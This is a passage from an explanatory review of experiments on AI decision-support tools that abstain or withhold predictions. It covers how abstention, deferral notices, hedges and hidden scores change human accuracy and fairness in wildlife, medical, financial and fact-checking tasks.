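A system's abstention rate can be similar across genders but differ by age. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined a system that predicts whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly and abstains on about 20% of cases. The rate was 19–22% for every gender category, but 15–18% for pupils in Years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for those in Years 9 to 11. The paper suggests that older pupils get harder questions and does not consider the difference unfair. That may be right, but abstention rates alone can't settle it, because they don't show how accurate the remaining predictions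 are for each age group.

Abstaining more often on one group can also be a legal problem. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers UK lenders whose systems are less certain about under-represented applicants. Those applicants would more often face a slower review by a loan officer without the system's help, even if nobody intended this. The paper argues that this could be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. It considers showing every prediction and flagging the uncertain ones legally safer, but acknowledges that the flag might not improve decisions.

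Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, have the system also withhold predictions that look unfair, for example because similar people from another group got a different result. The reviewer sees why each prediction was withheld. This reduced differences in error rates between groups among the predictions the system kept, but whether the people whose predictions were withheld are treated more fairly depends on the reviewer.

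### Checking who benefits

An auditor can check each group's coverage and selective risk with the logs described earlier. To check whether groups benefit equally, the auditor also needs to know what doctors decided with the tool and what they would have decided without it. A hospital could estimate the benefit by showing doctors the tool in a randomly chosen half of cases and comparing the gain in accuracy for each group.

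Checking whether groups benefit equally takes far more data than checking whether they get equal coverage. Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two equally large groups. If coverage is near 90%, it needs about 1,130 cases to detect a difference in coverage. If doctors are right about 75% of the time, it needs about 9,400 to detect a difference in benefit, because each group's benefit is itself a difference between two uncertain accuracy figures. If one group made up only 6.5% of cases, like the older people in the photograph task, detecting that difference in benefit would take about 39,000 cases.

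Few hospitals could run such a trial for every tool and every group, but they can ask the manufacturer for each group's coverage, set sizes and answer rate together, since a tool can equalise any one of these by making another less equal. A manufacturer that claims its tool benefits all groups equally should have to show data on doctors' decisions.

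## Experiments on withholding the AI's prediction

Simulations of an abstaining tool assume that people who learn it has abstained will decide as they would have without it. In the earlier skin example, a drop of two percentage points in the doctor's accuracy on photographs where the tool abstained cancelled the tool's benefit. Experiments have found larger changes in accuracy, both increases and decreases.

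### A notice that made people more accurate

Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption on photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Their system classified most photographs on its own as containing an animal or not, and deferred the remaining 1% or so to people. They estimated that this would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to three. The model was right on only 58% of the deferred photographs, compared with 98% of the rest.

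The researchers showed 198 online participants 80 of the deferred photographs, chosen so that the model was right on half. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. The table gives people's accuracy. The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
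|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | About 56% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | About 59% |

People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that being told about the deferral made people concentrate harder, because it suggested that the photograph was difficult. This is a guess, since they didn't record how long people took.

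The notice may also have helped less than the table suggests. The same people saw photographs with and without it, so they may have taken a missing notice as a sign that the photograph was easy, and looked less carefully. In that case, people who had never heard of the AI might have scored higher than 58.4%.

Showing the prediction lowered accuracy because wrong predictions reduced it more than right ones raised it. On photographs that the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 percentage points less than with no message. On photographs that it got right, the prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. Without seeing the prediction, people agreed with the model on 70% of the photographs it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so wrong predictions could change more answers than right ones could.

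People also had some reason to expect better advice than they got, because the model was right in nine of the ten practice examples but only half the time in the test. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other datasets, other uses of AI or more expert users. Two specialists who work with the Serengeti photographs took the same test and also did better with the notice, though combining it with the prediction had a slightly different effect.

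### A blank that clinicians may have read as "no"

Jabbour and colleagues found a less encouraging result in medicine. They asked 259 clinicians from nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Each cause needs its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of them. The AI scored each cause separately, so it could abstain on one and still show its scores for the other two.

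Each clinician treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the AI withheld certain predictions, nearly all of them wrong, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the decisions those predictions were about.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
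|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The rows come from separate statistical models, so they don't fit together exactly. But they show that withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatments, while missed treatments stayed as common as before. Jabbour and colleagues note that in this condition a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would see a partial recovery and could overlook the continued undertreatment.

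One possible explanation is that clinicians took the abstention to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. To try to prevent this, the researchers made clinicians confirm before continuing that an abstaining AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Another possible explanation is that the scores still on screen drew attention to the other causes. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and a blank for heart failure may treat only the pneumonia.

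This second explanation could account for part of the difference from the wildlife experiment, where the AI showed either its whole prediction or nothing. If so, a skin tool that withheld its melanoma score but displayed its score for a benign mole would be riskier than one that showed no scores for the photograph.

The evidence that clinicians missed more treatments is good but not conclusive. They always handled the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste could have affected the later ones. Tiredness seems an unlikely explanation, though, because clinicians didn't also give more unnecessary treatments. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the study was too imprecise to show that clinicians did as well as they would have alone. The researchers compared each AI group with the cases without AI, not with each other, so the apparent recovery from 50% to 55%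 is less certain than the initial drop to 50%.

Some clinicians seemed to respond differently from others:

| Clinicians | Accuracy with no AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 191 physicians | 62% | 52% | 54% |
| 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 66% | 48% | 61% |
| 78 who had used such tools before | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| 181 who had not | 64% | 52% | 55% |

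When the AI abstained, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used such a tool, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues present these comparisons as exploratory and did not test them, because the groups were too small. Experience might teach people what an abstention means, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and either difference could have affected the results.

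### Abstaining with the answers in hand

Jabbour and colleagues chose which of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold by comparing them with the true diagnoses, not by using a real abstention rule. They chose 28 to withhold, of which only about 11% were correct. The other 107 were shown to everyone, and 91% of those were correct. This let them study how clinicians respond to abstention without also testing how well a particular rule finds errors.

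No rule based on calibrated confidence could select such bad predictions, because they were yes-or-no answers, and a calibrated model's preferred answer to a yes-or-no question is right at least half the time. If a designer did have a rule that found predictions with 11% accuracy, reversing them would be more useful than withholding them, since the reversed predictions would be right 89% of the time.

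A real rule would therefore have to withhold many more correct predictions to catch the same number of wrong ones. Clinicians would lose the help of those correct predictions and might still misread the abstentions. Showing every prediction would also look better by comparison, because the withheld predictions would be right more than 11% of the time. So withholding predictions will probably help less in practice than the rise from 50% to 55% suggests, and it could make decisions worse.

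### The effect on advice that people do see

The simulations also assume that people treat the tool's remaining answers the same way whether or not it sometimes abstains. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this assumption directly in the experiment mentioned earlier, which also found that abstention affects self-perceived experts differently from other people.

In the experiment, 455 people each made eight personal finance choices, such as which credit card to take. Each choice had two good options and at least two poor ones. For one group, the AI advised on all eight choices. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two choices that the researchers picked at random from the third to the sixth. The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise when it judged that its input would help.

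In the last two choices, the AI advised everyone, always recommending a good option that the person had not picked. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% switched to this option if the AI had abstained earlier, compared with 38% if it had advised every time. Among the other 340 people, 68% switched if the AI had abstained earlier and 73% if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Weighted by group size, the two effects almost exactly cancel out, so an average over everyone would have shown almost no effect of abstention.

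Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from becoming less willing to accept advice. Before the first abstention, both groups of these experts accepted advice at about the same rate when their own first answer was poor. Afterwards, the rate fell from 57% to 41% among those who always received advice, but rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, among those whose AI had abstained.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing advice. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI abstained (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that reduced effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the difference of about 15 points unexplained.

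Another possible explanation is that unhelpful advice made the experts less willing to accept later advice. The group that always received advice got recommendations for another good option in place of the two abstentions, even if their own choice was already good. The researchers found no sign that people who had encountered more disagreement accepted less advice later, though with so few experts this check could easily have missed an effect.

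All the advice in this experiment was correct, so accepting it could do no harm, and exploratory results suggest that it also improved the self-rated experts' final answers. But a doctor who becomes more receptive to a real tool's advice will presumably also accept more wrong advice. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the selective risk, which is the tool's error rate on the cases it answers.

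### An answer on screen replaces "I don't know"

People can abstain too. A doctor who isn't sure about a mole can order a biopsy or ask a colleague, but seeing an AI's answer may make this less likely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this possibility, with 3,132 people.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong, so that people would gain nothing by relying on it.

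In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In a repeat with a new group, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the experiments without money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access raised people's average confidence in their answers from 30 to 76 out of 100.

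Financial incentives changed this only a little. In one experiment, people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those without AI declined 41% of the time and answered 27% correctly, so they lost about 3 cents on average over six questions. Those with access to AI declined 8% of the time and answered 16% correctly, so they lost about 36 cents on average. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it often does in a search engine. When money was at stake, people declined 7% of the time with the AI and 39% without it.

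Repeating the AI's answer was less foolish than these losses suggest. Someone who believes that an AI is usually right has good reason to do so, and participants couldn't know that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what happens when the advice is usually correct, in which case declining would often be a mistake.

The AI in these experiments never abstained, so they don't show whether an abstention would restore people's willingness to say "I don't know". But they do show that seeing a doubtful answer from the AI can reduce that willingness. Studies of accuracy usually miss this effect because most require participants to answer every question, as the wildlife experiment did for every photograph. A doctor who can order a biopsy when the AI abstains might avoid an error that she would have made if she had been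 required to answer.

### Showing the answer with a warning

A designer could show a doubtful answer with a warning instead of withholding it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these from Microsoft Copilot's answers and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

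| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% |
| Half the answers hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") | 72.8% |
| Half the answers hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but...") | 67.9% |

First-person hedges recovered most of the accuracy that people had lost by seeing the AI's answers. The improvement with impersonal hedges could be due to chance.

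The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. In the first-person group, people were about equally accurate on hedged answers (76%) and unhedged ones (74%). The hedges therefore seem to have made people more careful with all answers, rather than helping them pick out the wrong ones. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers might work better, but this experiment couldn't show that.

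Random hedges also show that a display can improve decisions without being honest in the sense used here, since "I'm not sure" doesn't give a frequency that an auditor could check. The first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again, which could matter if its answers were usually right.

People without AI did best partly because they looked things up. They said they had used their own internet search for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged answers. They also finished faster, in an average of 1.6 minutes per question instead of 2.1. Withholding an answer may therefore be more useful when the person has a better source to consult. But the AI was right only half the time, no better than chance, so these results are weak evidence about withholding a good system's answers.

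### Hiding only the uncertain predictions

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) directly compared showing uncertain predictions with withholding them. About 2,000 online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers recalibrated these estimates before using them.

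They compared five arrangements, and the table adds a sixth in which the AI decides everything. "Uncertain" means a score from the mid-30s to the high 60s per cent, though the exact limits varied.

| Confident predictions | Uncertain predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides | Person decides, sees the score | 74.9% |
| AI decides | Person decides, score withheld | 74.7% |
| AI decides | AI decides | 73.3% |
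| Person decides, sees "24%" or "81%" | Person decides, sees "57%" | 72.5% |
| Person decides, sees the score | Person decides, sees the score | 72.3% |
| Person decides, score withheld | Person decides, score withheld | 68.9% |

When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its scores for the uncertain cases made almost no difference (74.9% with the scores, 74.7% without). But when people made all the decisions, withholding every score lowered their performance by more than three percentage points. The confident predictions therefore contained nearly all the useful information.

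The row with three possible scores is the closest to a tool that abstains when it is unsure and advises on every other case. The "57%" was the average score for all the uncertain statements, so people who saw it learned that the AI was unsure about a statement but not which answer it favored. People shown these three scores did as well as people shown the exact score for every statement.

People lost the most accuracy by overruling predictions that were probably right. When the score was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. In this task, an abstention rule that withheld only uncertain predictions would not have stopped people from overruling the confident ones.

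To predict the best arrangement, the researchers estimated a function V(x), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated score of x. Suppose half of the uncertain statements score 0.40 and half score 0.60. If the tool withholds these scores, people know only that the average is 0.50. Showing them is better if

½ V(0.40) + ½ V(0.60) > V(0.50).

This holds if V is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards like a bowl. The estimated graph had roughly this shape but was nearly flat in the middle, so showing the uncertain scores could help only slightly.

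Withholding the AI's scores can improve accuracy if seeing them makes people check less. At a score of 0.50, people in the first stage of the study were right about 62% of the time. If scores of 0.40 and 0.60 made them check less and their accuracy fell to 60%, withholding the scores would be better by two points. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which people were more accurate with a less precise AI, because the more precise one led them to put in much less effort. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' own study also spent less time on statements with confident scores, but this did not cancel the benefit of the information.

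The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the score they see, which was not quite true. People who saw no scores did about two points better than the researchers had predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI tend to be easy for people too. The main comparison, 74.9% with 74.7%, doesn't depend on this assumption because the researchers measured both figures directly.

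GPT-4o is also an old model. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement still sent some statements to people, but it was hardly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This result is for statements whose truth anyone can look up, and it may not hold for a doctor who has information about the patient that the model lacks.

### Unlabelled scans in German breast screening

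Radiologists have used an abstaining AI in routine care. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied breast screening at 12 German sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The AI left scans unlabelled when it was uncertain, and the radiologists read them without its advice.

The study included 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. According to the summary in *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, 260,739 of them had AI-supported readings. Radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than in ordinary readings by two radiologists. That implies about 5.7 per 1,000 without AI, or one extra cancer detected for every 1,000 women screened. Radiologists also called back a smaller share of women for further tests when they used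 the AI.

This is a far larger and more realistic test than any of the experiments, but the women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. If the women in the AI group had a higher risk of cancer, or if more skilled radiologists read their scans, detection would have been higher even without the AI.

The study also compared a complete AI system with no AI, so any benefit could have come from the labels on the confident scans. We can't tell from the overall figures whether radiologists read the unlabelled scans better or worse than they would have without the AI. Researchers would have to show the AI's prediction on a random half of the uncertain scans to find out.

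### When a hidden prediction would have helped

The wildlife experiment allows a rough estimate of when a prediction is worth showing. Showing it raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If a share q of the hidden predictions would have been right, showing them changes accuracy by

5.1 × q − 8.7 × (1 − q) percentage points.

Showing the model's predictions for the photographs it deferred would raise accuracy if the model were right on more than about 63% of them. It was right on 58% of all the photographs it deferred, so showing those predictions would have lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. If it had been right on 75%, showing them would have raised accuracy by about 1.7 points.

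An abstention rule can easily hide predictions above this level. On a yes-or-no question, a calibrated tool with a cut-off of 0.80 withholds every answer with a 50% to 80% chance of being right. According to the wildlife figures, people would have done better if they had seen the answers above 63%. Chow's rule, which sets the cut-off from the penalties for errors and abstentions, avoids this problem only if the designer's penalty for an abstention reflects how well people decide without the prediction.

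The 63% applies only to those people and photographs. It would be lower for people good at spotting wrong predictions and higher for people who follow the AI uncritically. In the fact-checking experiment, where people could look for evidence, showing the uncertain predictions neither noticeably helped nor harmed them.

An accurate prediction can also mislead people. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who count the same evidence twice, once when they see it themselves and again through the AI's prediction. Suppose 10% of a doctor's patients have melanoma, which is odds of 1 to 9. An irregular border triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. The skin tool also detects the border and scores melanoma at 0.25. If the doctor treats this score as separate evidence and triples the odds again, they become 9 to 9, or a 50% chance. With the earlier losses of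 10 for a missed melanoma and 5 for a needless referral, the doctor should refer only if the chance is above one third. The doctor would therefore refer a patient they would have dismissed after seeing only the border or only the score.

In this model, withholding the prediction is best when the AI is weak and its information partly overlaps with the person's. If there is little overlap, people benefit from seeing the prediction even if they double count the shared information, because most of the AI's information is new to them. If there is more overlap, they benefit only when the AI is capable enough for its new information to outweigh the harm from double counting.

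In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that professional radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average their performance did not improve. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these errors can be corrected, most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

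The same question arises for prediction sets, since Zhang and colleagues' image experiment suggested that showing nothing may be as good as showing a very long set. In either case, a hospital can't answer it from decisions its doctors made before they had the tool. It would have to show the output in a random half of the uncertain cases and withhold it in the rest. It would need about 6,100 uncertain cases with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the notice in the wildlife experiment.
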